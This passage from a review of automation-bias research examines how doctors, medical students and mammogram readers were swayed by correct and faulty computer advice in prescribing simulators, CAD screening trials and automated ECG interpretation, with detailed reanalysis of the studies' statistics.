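The 24% measures the system's influence, not the harm it did. According to Goddard, Dreiseitl and Binder did not record the system's accuracy, so most of the changes could have been improvements. Goddard gives the count as 86 changes in 357 cases and writes that this compares well with her own experiment, where general practitioners changed 22.5% of their prescriptions. But her figure is a share of all cases, while Dreiseitl and Binder counted only cases where the dermatologist and the system disagreed. If every dermatologist rated every photograph, there were 1,300 ratings, and the 86 changes are about 7% of them. On that basis, the general practitioners changed their answers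 about three times as often. One reason may be that a doctor can revise a prescription in many ways but can only reverse a decision about whether to operate.

### General practitioners and a simulated adviser

In Goddard's online experiment, each of the 26 general practitioners read a short case, typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 6. The next page showed advice from a simulated program, and the doctor could then keep or change the prescription. In one case, a young man had a swollen, infected elbow after a fall. The correct advice was an antibiotic, flucloxacillin, and the wrong advice was an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen, which would have left the infection untreated.

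Across 520 cases, the advice raised the share of correct prescriptions from 50.4% to 58.3%. The doctors changed 68 wrong prescriptions to correct ones and 27 correct prescriptions to wrong ones. Fifteen of the 26 doctors made at least one of these harmful changes, so the errors were not confined to a few unusually trusting people.

The doctors could have changed their minds without any advice, as in Friedman's study, but Goddard's design helps rule this out. The simulator randomly chose which six of the 20 scenarios would come with wrong advice for each doctor. If the doctors had only had second thoughts, the direction of their changes would not have depended on that choice. But they were more likely to switch to a correct prescription when the advice was correct (p = 0.0001) and to an incorrect one when the advice was incorrect (p < 0.05).

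Goddard concludes that the doctors may have been unable to tell good advice from bad, and a rough calculation supports her. It assumes that the doctors were equally accurate at first on the scenarios with correct and with wrong advice, and that every switch between a right and a wrong answer followed the advice. On those assumptions, they corrected about 38% of their wrong answers when the advice was right and gave up about 34% of their right answers when it was wrong. Doctors who knew the right answer should have been much harder to sway than doctors who did not, but the difference was small.

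On the same assumptions, correct advice raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 17.3, so a program would have to be right about 48% of the time to break even. The simulated program was right 70% of the time.

The doctors changed their prescriptions mainly when they were unsure. Their average confidence in their first answer was 3.76 in the cases where they switched and 4.5 in the others. Deferring more when in doubt is sensible, but it can still lead doctors to drop a correct answer they are unsure of. After the advice, average confidence rose slightly, from 4.36 to 4.54, even though 30% of the advice was wrong.

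The role of trust was less certain. Doctors who said at the end that they trusted the simulator had changed more answers than those who distrusted it. They had also made more harmful switches, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Because Goddard asked the question after the last scenario, doctors who had taken a lot of advice may have concluded from this that they trusted it. Their general trust in decision support, which they had rated at the start, made no difference.

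Four doctors called the simulator unreliable, yet each had changed two to four prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two had made harmful switches. A tester in the pilot study, who evidently knew what the experiment was about, still changed a depression prescription from fluoxetine to the wrong drug and reported "a very real sense of falling for the automation bias".

Doctors with more clinical experience changed their answers less often (the correlation between years of experience and number of changes was −0.61). Experience had no significant correlation with accuracy, either before or after the advice, so the more experienced doctors presumably rejected good advice along with the bad. They made fewer harmful switches, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

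Scenario difficulty also had a limited effect. The doctors prescribed less accurately in the hard scenarios than in the medium ones, but did not make significantly more harmful switches. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reported the same pattern in their 2014 journal article on the experiment, according to Lyell and colleagues.

These comparisons are weak because the experiment was small. Goddard had calculated that she needed 72 participants. A mailing company sent invitations to 3,005 general practitioners, of whom 119 opened the email and 23 clicked through to the study. She had to drop a planned test of time pressure, and she had only 27 harmful switches for comparing trusting doctors with distrustful ones, or junior doctors with senior ones. Only a very large effect of trust or experience would have shown up. The few who took part may also have been unusually interested in medical software.

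Another problem is that the scoring may have made both helpful and harmful switches look somewhat more common than they were. When a doctor first named the right drug but no dose, Goddard marked that answer according to what the doctor did next. The first answer counted as wrong if the doctor then added the right dose, and as right if the doctor adopted a wrong dose from the program. Identical first answers could therefore get different marks, and in both cases a borderline answer was counted as a switch.

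### Wrong alerts and missing ones

Goddard's simulator offered a suggestion for every case, while Lyell and colleagues studied false alerts and missing ones.

Each of the 120 medical students prescribed for nine patients: three without decision support, three with correct alerts, and three with faulty software that missed the genuine error and flagged a safe drug. The scenarios were typical of the work junior doctors do when admitting a patient to hospital. A panel of doctors and pharmacists helped write them, and the genuine errors were meant to be unambiguous. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

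The researchers told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", so they should always double-check them against the built-in drug reference and rely on the reference if the two disagreed. A short video showed the students how to use the reference.

The experiment also varied the workload. In each set of three scenarios, one listed three drugs, another listed three drugs and included an interruption, and the third listed eight drugs and had a longer patient history. The interruption came while the student was reading drug information, and the student had to calculate a dose before continuing.

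| | Missed the genuine error: no decision support | Correct alerts | Faulty software | Withheld the safe drug: no decision support | False alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three drugs | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Three drugs, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Eight drugs | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |
| All scenarios | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% | 7.4% | 64.3% |

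The faulty software worsened students' prescribing to a similar degree at every level of workload. Lyell and colleagues had expected longer scenarios to make the bias worse, but the experiment was not a very demanding test of that idea. Without decision support, students missed about half of the genuine errors whether the list had three drugs or eight, so the longer list apparently did not make the errors much harder to find. The interruptions were also mild, because the half-finished order was still on the screen when students returned and reminded them where they had stopped.

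The researchers had also chosen a sample size to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more between faulty software and none, so they could easily have missed smaller effects of workload. Automation bias could still be worse on a hospital ward, where a doctor may have several patients waiting and a phone ringing.

The errors occurred despite the instruction to double-check. The instruction may have prevented others, but there was no group without it for comparison.

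The reasons students typed when they overrode an alert give some idea of how they decided. Those who rightly overrode a false alert often referred to the drug reference. One wrote, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information". Those who wrongly overrode a correct alert tended to explain why the patient needed the drug, for example for pain or vomiting, or noted that the patient already took it regularly. Some students also gave these reasons when they overrode false alerts, even though they do not address whether the drug is dangerous, which suggests that the students were sometimes right by luck.

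The design may have exaggerated the number of missed errors. Every scenario contained exactly one genuine error, and although the researchers did not tell the students this, a student could have noticed it after a few patients. With the faulty software, such a student might have taken the false alert for the one error and stopped looking. Even a student who had not noticed might have relaxed after dealing with an alert. Whenever the software failed to flag the genuine error, it also displayed a false alert, so the experiment can't show how many errors students would have missed if the software had displayed nothing.

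### Who opened the drug reference

The simulated system logged every drug page that a student opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the log to measure how much the students checked in the six scenarios without interruptions. The students opened at least one page in 65% of these scenarios. Thirty-four students did so in all six, and 11 never did.

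When the faulty software gave no alert about the dangerous drug, significantly fewer students opened the page on that drug than with no decision support. There was no such drop with correct alerts, probably because the alert named the drug and linked to its page.

Reading time followed a slightly different pattern. In scenarios where they opened the reference, students spent 34% of their time on it without decision support, 27% with the faulty software and 18% with correct alerts. Reading less after a correct alert may be reasonable, since the alert leaves less to look up, but the students could not know in advance which alerts were correct. Because the researchers randomly assigned scenarios to conditions, the log is good evidence that decision support reduces checking.

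Students who checked less made more errors. With the faulty software, those who did not open the page on the dangerous drug were more likely to miss the error, and those who did not look up the drug named in a false alert were more likely to withhold it. Both relationships held in short and long scenarios. Without decision support, the relationship between checking less and making errors was clear only in the long scenarios.

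Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that less checking caused the additional errors. It probably caused some of them, since a student who doesn't know that two drugs interact is unlikely to find out without looking it up. But the students chose whether to open a page, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. A student who half-remembers that a drug is unsafe in kidney disease has a reason to look it up and is also more likely to reject it. In that case, some of the difference in errors is due to what the students already knew. An experiment that required half of the students, chosen at random, to open the relevant page would give a better estimate of how much checking reduces errors.

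Students often made errors even after opening the page. Among those who opened the page on the dangerous drug, 35% still missed the error when they had no decision support and 46% when they had the faulty software. Of those who looked up the drug named in a false alert, 46% withheld it even though the page contradicted the alert. Researchers had earlier found the same thing, which they call "looking but not seeing", in simulations of aviation and industrial process control.

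These students may have skimmed the page and missed the relevant line, or they may have read it and still believed the alert. Jovchevski and colleagues treat these as different failings. In weak automation bias, a person follows the computer without consulting easily available evidence. In strong automation bias, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the computer anyway. The log shows which students never looked, but not whether the others read carelessly or deferred to the alert.

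In a further analysis of the same experiment, students who missed genuine errors had experienced less mental load than those who caught them, which fits careless reading better than being overwhelmed. Students who obeyed false alerts showed no such difference. Many of them may have read the page properly and decided to trust the software over their own judgment, perhaps because wrongly withholding a drug seemed safer than wrongly giving one.

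### The rate of errors in the simulator and in practice

The faulty software did more harm to the students than correct alerts did good. Counting missed errors and withheld drugs equally, students made about 57 errors per 100 scenarios without decision support, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with the faulty software. (The total can exceed 100 because a student could make both errors with one patient.) Correct alerts therefore prevented 43 errors per 100 scenarios and the faulty software added 86, which gives a break-even accuracy of

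86 / (43 + 86) = 0.67, or 67%.

The software in the experiment was right in only half of the scenarios where it was switched on, so on balance the students would have been better off without it. If they had responded the same way to software that was right 90% of the time, it would have prevented about 30 errors per 100 scenarios.

This calculation still overstates the value of real alerts, because the scenarios contained so many dangerous drugs. Across the experiment, nine of the 42 drugs (21%) on each student's lists were genuine errors. Goddard cites a one-month study of 36,200 prescriptions in which the rate was 1.5%. At the lower rate, software has far fewer errors to catch but just as many opportunities to raise false alerts.

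Suppose a program checks 1,000 prescriptions, of which 15 are dangerous, and flags all 15 along with 20 of the 985 safe ones. If prescribers reacted as the students did, the correct alerts would stop about 6 dangerous prescriptions that would otherwise have gone through, and the false alerts would cause prescribers to withhold about 11 safe drugs. Whether the alerts do more good than harm depends on the drugs. Going without a painkiller for a day is usually much less serious than a lethal interaction, but going without a blood thinner may not be.

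The participants' inexperience also limits how far the figures apply to practice. Most rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair, and just seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing. Experienced doctors would presumably catch more of the errors unaided and recognise more of the false alerts. But Goddard's general practitioners had an average of 16 years of clinical experience, and wrong advice still reduced their correct answers by roughly a third. The two results are not directly comparable, because Goddard's doctors were choosing a treatment rather than checking a list for dangers, but they make it unlikely that experience alone would remove the bias.

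The participants in both experiments knew that a wrong answer would hurt nobody, which could have made them careless. But they also had no queue of patients and could take as long as they liked over each case.

The students' trust in the software is harder to compare with clinicians' trust on a ward. The students used it for only six patients, and the researchers had told them it was highly accurate. A hospital doctor may use the same system for years and learn how often it is wrong. Hospital clinicians override most of the alerts they see, so they would probably withhold fewer safe drugs than these students did. But this habit does not help them notice a danger when no alert appears.

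## Experiments in which mammogram readers saw wrong computer marks

A missing CAD prompt is harder for a mammogram reader to guard against than a false one, because there is no mark to examine and reject. Much of the experimental evidence on missing prompts comes from a British trial of the CAD program R2 ImageChecker and from a group at City University in London, who reanalysed the trial's data and ran two experiments of their own.

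Researchers can count missed cancers only if they know which films show cancer. In routine screening, readers don't know when they have missed one, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out, and the error may not be discovered until a later scan or until the woman has symptoms. Experimenters therefore use old films whose outcomes they already know.

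### A trial with no average effect

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, recruited 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians from British screening centres. Each read the mammograms of 180 women once with CAD and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20, which were found before the next round. Readers were told to study the films as usual before looking at the prompts, which appeared on a paper copy.

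CAD made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Readers missed 24.7% of the cancers without it and 24.2% with it, and they wrongly recalled about 18% of the healthy women either way. Taylor and colleagues then tried a second set of films that favoured CAD. Readers had previously missed all 44 cancers in this set, and the researchers preferentially chose cancers that CAD had prompted. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% with CAD, just short of significance.

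One explanation is that readers ignored the prompts. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues tested this in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005) by looking at the cases in which a reader made opposite decisions with and without CAD.

| | Right only with CAD | Right only without CAD | Net effect of CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct prompt | 147 | 113 | +34 |
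| Cancers without a correct prompt | 73 | 89 | −16 |
| Healthy women with no prompt | 103 | 42 | +61 |
| Healthy women with a false prompt | 443 | 495 | −52 |

Readers changed their decision in about one in six of the 8,974 pairs of readings. Most of these changes are probably ordinary inconsistency, as with Pilbery's paramedics, so the net figures are more informative. They are positive where CAD was right and negative where it was wrong, and the two nearly cancel out.

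For cancers, the direction of the changes was significantly associated with whether the prompts were correct (p = 0.027). That test treats all the readings as independent, which they are not, but a second test that used a single figure for each cancer gave a similar result (p = 0.045). These results are modest evidence that readers responded to the prompts.

The prompts had small effects on sensitivity. Correct prompts raised it by about 1.5 percentage points, and wrong or missing ones lowered it by about 2.1, so CAD had to prompt just under 60% of cancers correctly to break even. It prompted 45 of the 60 correctly, or 75%, and so raised sensitivity slightly overall. Without CAD, readers made 741 errors on cancers, 314 of them on cancers that CAD had prompted correctly. If they had recalled all of those with CAD and lost nothing elsewhere, their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 points.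 With CAD, they still missed correctly prompted cancers 279 times.

The clearest change was for healthy women whose films had no prompts. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of these women without CAD and 9.7% with it. The absence of prompts seems to have reassured readers, justifiably in these cases. The trial had too few unprompted cancers to show how the absence of prompts affects readers when cancer is present.

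### The same films with and without CAD

For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 cases in which CAD had failed unusually often. The CAD manufacturer supplied the films from its archive. Thirty of the cases showed cancer. CAD had prompted the cancer correctly in ten of these, placed prompts only on other parts of the film in 11, and placed no prompts in nine.

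Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read this set with CAD. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, because they only wanted to estimate how often people err when CAD does. But the readers recalled just 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% when using CAD in the trial. The researchers then gave the same films, without CAD, to 19 other readers to find out whether CAD's failures had misled the first group or these cancers were unusually hard to see. The second group recalled 68% of the cancers (p < 0.001 for the difference).

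| Correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers with a correct prompt | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with prompts only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no prompt | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women with a false prompt | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women with no prompt | 94% | 88% |

Both explanations were partly right. The nine cancers that CAD did not mark were hard to see, since readers found fewer than half of them even without CAD, but with CAD they found about a fifth.

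Six senior readers from the group without CAD then looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was. They thought few or no readers would recall seven of them, and they could not see some of these even with a magnifying glass. The researchers excluded six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. Sensitivity on the other 24 was 61% with CAD and 73% without it (p < 0.01). On the unprompted cancers, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without it.

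Four of the six invisible cancers were unprompted, so the comparison of 33% with 54% is based on only five films. The difference between the two groups of readers on those films was highly significant, but so few films give limited support to a claim about unprompted cancers in general.

The researchers added the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The group with CAD had 12 radiologists among its 20 readers, and the other had 6 among 19. The group with CAD also recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose cancer CAD had prompted correctly. Perhaps these readers were more reluctant to recall anyone. If the 9-point gap on correctly prompted cancers measures that reluctance, about 12 points of the 21-point gap on unprompted cancers can be attributed to the missing prompts. If correct prompts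 helped readers, as they did in the trial, the reluctance was greater and the missing prompts explain even less of the gap.

The readers with CAD also knew the tool from the trial, where it had correctly prompted 75% of the cancers. In this set it prompted only a third, and nobody told them. The researchers had tried to disguise the change, for example by including about as many correctly prompted cancers as in each of the trial's sets. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought that CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. The experiment therefore shows what may happen when a familiar tool suddenly gets worse. Readers who had always worked with a poor tool might trust it less.

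### Searching less or dismissing what one has seen

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing prompt could lead a reader to miss a cancer. The reader may search an unmarked film less thoroughly, expecting CAD to have marked anything important. Or the reader may notice an ambiguous shadow, see that CAD has not marked it, and decide it is harmless. In the second case the reader is using CAD to help with diagnosis, which its designers did not intend.

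Observations of readers at work support the second explanation. Over about a month, researchers watched people using CAD in the trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. One reader said of a difficult case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but decided to recall the woman. Others treated a missing prompt as a reason not to recall. Alberdi and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they had found no evidence of readers searching less, but thinking aloud would be unlikely to reveal this, since people can't comment on something they haven't noticed.

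Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues add a third possibility in a later review, *Computer Aided Detection*. A reader who expects prompts may dismiss an ambiguous shadow more quickly on the first look, assuming that CAD will mark it if it matters. If no prompt appears, the reader keeps the first decision. The reader has followed the procedure exactly, because he or she never reversed a decision to recall, but still misses a cancer that he or she would have recalled without CAD.

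Readers sometimes recall more women when they use CAD. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists recalled 42% of cancers with CAD and 32% without, but they also recalled 24% of healthy women instead of 17%. CAD had marked 82% of the healthy women's films, so readers saw few unmarked films that could reassure them.

Readers in the trial had marked each suspicious spot on a form and rated it from 1 to 5. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, entered these marks into a database and compared them with an expert's record of where the cancers were. They left out 14 cancers that every reader had recalled both times. The remaining 45 cases had 82 cancerous features, of which CAD had correctly prompted 48.

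Readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to rate a feature as suspicious with CAD than without it when CAD had correctly prompted the feature, and 3.7 points less likely when it had not. Both effects were significant, and together they left the average almost unchanged. The comparisons used the same readers with and without CAD, so a difference between two groups cannot explain these effects, though it might explain the results of the 2004 experiment. The 3.7-point loss is much smaller than the 21 points found in that experiment.

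Readers were also 4.7 points less likely to mark an unprompted cancerous feature at all. If they had seen these features and only become less worried about them, they would probably have given more low ratings and left fewer features off the form. This seems to favour the idea that readers searched less, though some may not have bothered to mark a shadow they had already dismissed.

False prompts also made readers 4.9 points more likely to rate a harmless feature as suspicious, a larger change than true prompts produced on cancers. Some of these errors may have counted as successes in the trial, because in 13.5% of the decisions to recall a woman with one of the 45 cancers, the reader had picked out the wrong part of the film. Further tests might still have found her cancer. The rate was the same with and without CAD, so it does not account for the effects of the prompts, but recalls of this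 kind may help explain an odd result in the 2004 experiment. Six of the 19 readers without CAD recalled a woman whose cancer the senior readers had judged nearly impossible to find, and four recalled another such woman, while nobody with CAD recalled either. The readers who did may well have been reacting to something else on the film.

Other researchers have found similar losses. According to Alberdi and colleagues, Zheng's group had seven radiologists read mammograms with no prompts and with four sets of prompts of varying quality. When CAD prompted fewer of the cancers and produced more false prompts, the radiologists missed more cancers in unprompted areas. In an experiment by Taplin's group, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. Their average sensitivity again barely changed, from 63.2% without CAD to 62% with it, according to Patient Care Online's *mammograms meaning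 radiologists reign over computer*. But with CAD they did better on visible cancers that it had prompted and worse on those it had not. Patterson and Kunar's *The message matters* (2024) describes this over-reliance on faulty CAD as an established effect in laboratory studies of cancer detection.

### Is it rational to trust a missing prompt?

Alberdi and colleagues raise an objection to calling any of this a bias. CAD marks most healthy women's films somewhere, so a film with no prompts is unusual and may be good evidence that the woman is healthy. In their review, they write that telling readers to ignore missing prompts may be "normatively incorrect", meaning that it could lead to worse decisions than giving missing prompts some weight.

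A likelihood ratio measures how strong this evidence is. It is the share of cancers with no prompt divided by the share of healthy women with no prompt. A ratio of 1 would make a missing prompt worthless as evidence, and a ratio near 0 would make it almost conclusive. In the 2004 set, 9 of 30 cancers and 18 of 30 healthy women had no prompt, so the ratio is

(9/30) / (18/30) = 0.5

A missing prompt therefore halves the odds of cancer. (The article's text gives CAD's specificity on these films as 27%, which would mean only eight unprompted healthy women and a ratio of about 1.1. But the counts in its table add up correctly to 60 films, so they are probably right.)

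The trial used three sets of 60 films. The sets had one or two unprompted cancers each, and between 6 and 11 unprompted healthy women. Since one set had the lowest count and another the highest, the three sets together must have had four or five unprompted cancers out of 60, and between 23 and 28 unprompted healthy women out of 120. The ratio of the first proportion to the second is therefore between 0.29 and 0.43. Figures in the 2005 reanalysis imply only 21 unprompted healthy women, which would allow a ratio of up to 0.48.

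A missing prompt was only somewhat weaker evidence against cancer in the 2004 experiment than in the trial, because CAD left more cancers unprompted but also more healthy women. The share of unprompted films that showed a cancer changed more, from about one in six in the trial to 9 out of 27, or one in three, in the experiment.

With a ratio of 0.5, a missing prompt should change only close decisions. Suppose a reader recalls women when the chance of cancer is above 3%, and thinks a shadow has a 4% chance of being cancer. The missing prompt halves the odds from 1:24 to 1:48, or about 2%, so the reader can reasonably decide not to recall the woman. If the shadow had looked 40% likely to be cancer, the missing prompt would lower the chance to 25%, and the reader should still recall her.

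*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) tested a later version of the same software on a larger sample with few cancers, closer to ordinary screening. The software placed no prompt on 108 of 312 films from women with cancer and 306 of 861 from healthy women, which are nearly equal shares (a ratio of 0.97). But doctors diagnosed most of these cancers only in the years after the mammogram, and many may not have been visible on it. CAD prompted 80 of the 85 cancers that readers had found at the original screening, so at most five of these cases had no prompt at all, and the ratio for them is no higher than 0.17. A missing prompt was therefore strong evidence against a cancer that readers could find at the time, but almost no evidence about whether the woman would develop one later.

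In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, readers recalled 29 of the 193 cancers that CAD had not correctly prompted. Gilbert and colleagues conclude from this that missing prompts did not mislead the readers. However, the same people did not read the films without CAD, so it is unknown how many more of these cancers they would have recalled without it.

A bigger difficulty for the rational defence is that people and CAD tend to miss the same cancers. Without CAD, readers in the trial missed 14% of the cancers that CAD prompted correctly and 57% of the others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, grouped the trial's cancers by how many unaided readers had missed them. CAD had correctly prompted 4 of the 15 cancers that at least half of these readers missed, and 37 of the other 45.

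A reader who is unsure about a shadow needs to know how often CAD fails to mark cancers that look like it. CAD left 11 of the 15 difficult cancers (73%) unmarked. If it also left 80% of similar but harmless shadows unmarked (an invented figure, since nobody measured this), the likelihood ratio for a missing prompt would be 0.73/0.80, or about 0.9, and the missing prompt would barely change the probability that the shadow was cancer. So even if it can be rational to find an unmarked film reassuring in general, it can be a mistake to let the missing prompt settle a doubtful case.

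Even then, whether the habit does harm overall depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against needless tests. Suppose CAD is used to screen 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, and leaves films unprompted about as often as in the trial. Roughly 2,000 healthy women and six women with cancer would have no prompts. If wrong recalls in this group fell by 5.8 percentage points, as in the trial, about 115 healthy women would avoid further tests. If sensitivity fell by 21 points, as in the 2004 experiment, readers would miss one or two more cancers. In practice, far fewer than 115 women would avoid tests, because readers in ordinary screening recall far fewer healthy women than those in the trial did. Gilbert's readers recalled under 2% of the healthy women without prompts.

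### Gains for some readers and losses for others

Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed the trial to test whether CAD affected more and less skilled readers differently. They scored each reader's ability to tell cancers from healthy cases by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1. A reader who recalls 80% of women with cancer and 20% of healthy women scores 0.6, while one who recalls women at random scores 0. Without CAD, the 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

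The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimated the chance of a reader recalling a cancer, with and without CAD, from the reader's score and the difficulty of the cancer. The estimated effect of CAD changed from positive to negative at a score of around 0.65. Six readers scored at least that much, and their sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points with CAD (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The other 44 readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8).

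These two effects are enough to explain why the trial's average barely changed. A 1.6% gain on the 44 readers' roughly 1,980 decisions about the easier cancers is about 32 more correct decisions. A 14.5% loss on the other six readers' roughly 90 decisions about the difficult cancers is about 13 fewer. The net gain of 19 is almost the same as the 18 in the full data, so the other combinations of readers and cancers contributed almost nothing to the total. Over nearly 3,000 decisions, that gain is 0.6 percentage points.

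A different mix of readers could have reversed the result. If 25 of the 50 had been like the top six, the same effects would have produced about 18 more correct decisions on the easier cancers and 54 fewer on the difficult ones. This is one reason to expect evaluations of CAD in different screening centres to disagree.

The split between more and less able readers is less certain than the arithmetic. Taylor and colleagues had looked for a difference between the two groups and found no evidence of one. Povyakalo and colleagues, who describe their analysis as exploratory, chose their dividing lines after seeing where the effects seemed largest. This tends to exaggerate the effects and makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

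Luck may also have contributed to this pattern. The researchers identified the best readers by their results without CAD, and some of those readers had probably been lucky. They would have done a little worse the second time with or without CAD, while the weaker readers would have done a little better. This effect, called regression to the mean, would produce the same pattern as a tool that helps weak readers and hinders strong ones. Povyakalo and colleagues think it had little influence, because readers' scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), so this finding does not rule out regression to the mean.

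The 2008 analysis of individual features is a better check because it rated readers on their combined results with and without CAD, so readers who did well without CAD by chance no longer make CAD look harmful. It still found that correct prompts helped the less able readers, who made up more than two-thirds of the group, while the best 10 to 20% missed more cancerous features of medium difficulty with CAD than without it.

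Missing prompts cannot explain that loss, since CAD had correctly marked all of these features. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have distracted the best readers. They also suggest that these readers had seen so many false prompts that a mark on a doubtful shadow made them less suspicious of it.

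## Patient records of ECG errors that doctors did not correct

All of these experiments used cases in which a wrong answer could no longer affect a patient. To study the effects of computer errors in practice, researchers have searched hospital and clinic archives for ECGs on which the machine printed a particular diagnosis. Experts reread the tracings to identify those the computer got wrong. The researchers then check each patient's record to see whether the treating doctor corrected the diagnosis and, if not, which drugs and tests followed.

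Most of this work concerns atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating regularly. Clots can form there and cause a stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting but make bleeding more likely. A false diagnosis can lead to a risky treatment with no benefit. Atrial fibrillation appears on an ECG as an irregular rhythm with missing P waves. Extra heartbeats can also make a rhythm irregular, and electrical noise can hide the P waves, so both programs and people make mistakes.

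### What counts as a computer error

Published error rates differ widely. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, found that about 39% of automatic readings were incorrect in 526 adults with cardiovascular complaints. (They also give the number of wrong readings as 193 instead of 208, which would make the rate 37%.) The Japanese task force's *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* gives a rate of 2.2%, from 50,000 consecutive ECGs at medical check-ups.

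The gap probably has little to do with the two groups' use of different machines. Kraik and colleagues counted a reading as wrong if it missed any abnormality or reported one that was not there, including details such as the direction of the heart's electrical axis. Their patients also had symptoms, and many were old. The error rate was 46% for people aged 60 or over and 32% for younger people. People at a check-up are mostly healthy, and programs rarely misread normal tracings.

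Shah and Rubin (2007), in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, provide figures that show how much the mix of patients matters. They compared a program with two experts on 2,112 randomly selected ECGs. The program correctly identified 95% of normal (sinus) rhythms but only 53.5% of all other rhythms. If q is the share of ECGs with an abnormal rhythm, the program's overall error rate is

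0.05(1 − q) + 0.465q

In the study's sample, 17% of rhythms were abnormal, which gives an error rate of 12%. The same program would have an error rate of about 7% in a clinic where 5% of rhythms were abnormal, and about 22% on a heart ward where 40% were.

The rate can also vary severalfold within a single set of ECGs, depending on which patients and errors are counted. *Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm* (Poon, Okin and Kligfield, 2005) reviewed 4,297 consecutive recordings at a university hospital and found that 13.2% of the computer's rhythm statements needed revision. Without the patients who had pacemakers, the figure was 7.8%, including 3.8% that involved the main rhythm. Most of the rest concerned extra beats. According to NewYork-Presbyterian (2005), the hospital where the researchers worked, the program failed on 258 of 343 patients with pacemakers,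 mostly because it did not recognise the very small signal of a modern pacemaker. The manufacturer was already redesigning that part of the system, so the 13.2% describes the machines of the time.

The same errors can give a high or low error rate, depending on which tracings are counted. In *Accuracy of diagnosing atrial fibrillation on electrocardiogram by primary care practitioners*, Mant, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2007) screened people aged 65 or over in central England. The software reported atrial fibrillation on 200 tracings and was wrong about 21 of them. Those 21 errors were 10.5% of its diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, but only 0.9% of the 2,341 tracings from people without it. A doctor reading a printed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation needs the first figure, because it measures how often that diagnosis was wrong.

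The experts who judge the program may also be subject to automation bias. In the study by Poon and colleagues, one cardiologist reviewed each computer statement, and a second reviewed only those the first disagreed with. If the first cardiologist accepted a wrong statement, it counted as correct, so the true error rate may be higher than 13.2%. Kraik and colleagues avoided this problem by having two cardiologists assess the ECGs without seeing the computer's reading.

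Manufacturers' own tests may have the same weakness. In *Enhanced Rhythm Analysis for Resting ECG Using Spectral and Time-domain Techniques*, Farrell, Xue and Young tested a new program for GE on 69,957 ECGs from four hospitals, using the confirmed reading of each as the standard. The doctors who confirmed those readings had presumably seen an earlier program's output. Wherever they had left an error in that output uncorrected, the new program would have been marked wrong for identifying the rhythm correctly.

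### False diagnoses of atrial fibrillation

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, retrieved 2,298 ECGs on which the computer had diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The diagnosis was wrong on 442 of them (19%), which came from 382 of the 1,085 patients (35%). The share of patients is higher because people who really had atrial fibrillation tended to have several ECGs, while most of those with a false diagnosis had only one misread ECG.

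In 92 of the 382 patients (24%), the doctor who ordered the ECG did not correct the error. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart's rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Forty-three had a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation. This diagnosis is hard to remove because the condition comes and goes, so a normal ECG the following month does not contradict it.

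Bogun and colleagues report that the 39 patients who received needless treatment were 10% of everyone the computer had misdiagnosed. Lindow and colleagues write instead that the errors changed the clinical management of 42% of patients. They probably divided the same 39 patients by the 92 whose doctors did not correct the diagnosis. The 10% figure is useful for estimating the risk after a wrong printout, and the 42% figure for estimating the risk once the doctor has accepted it.

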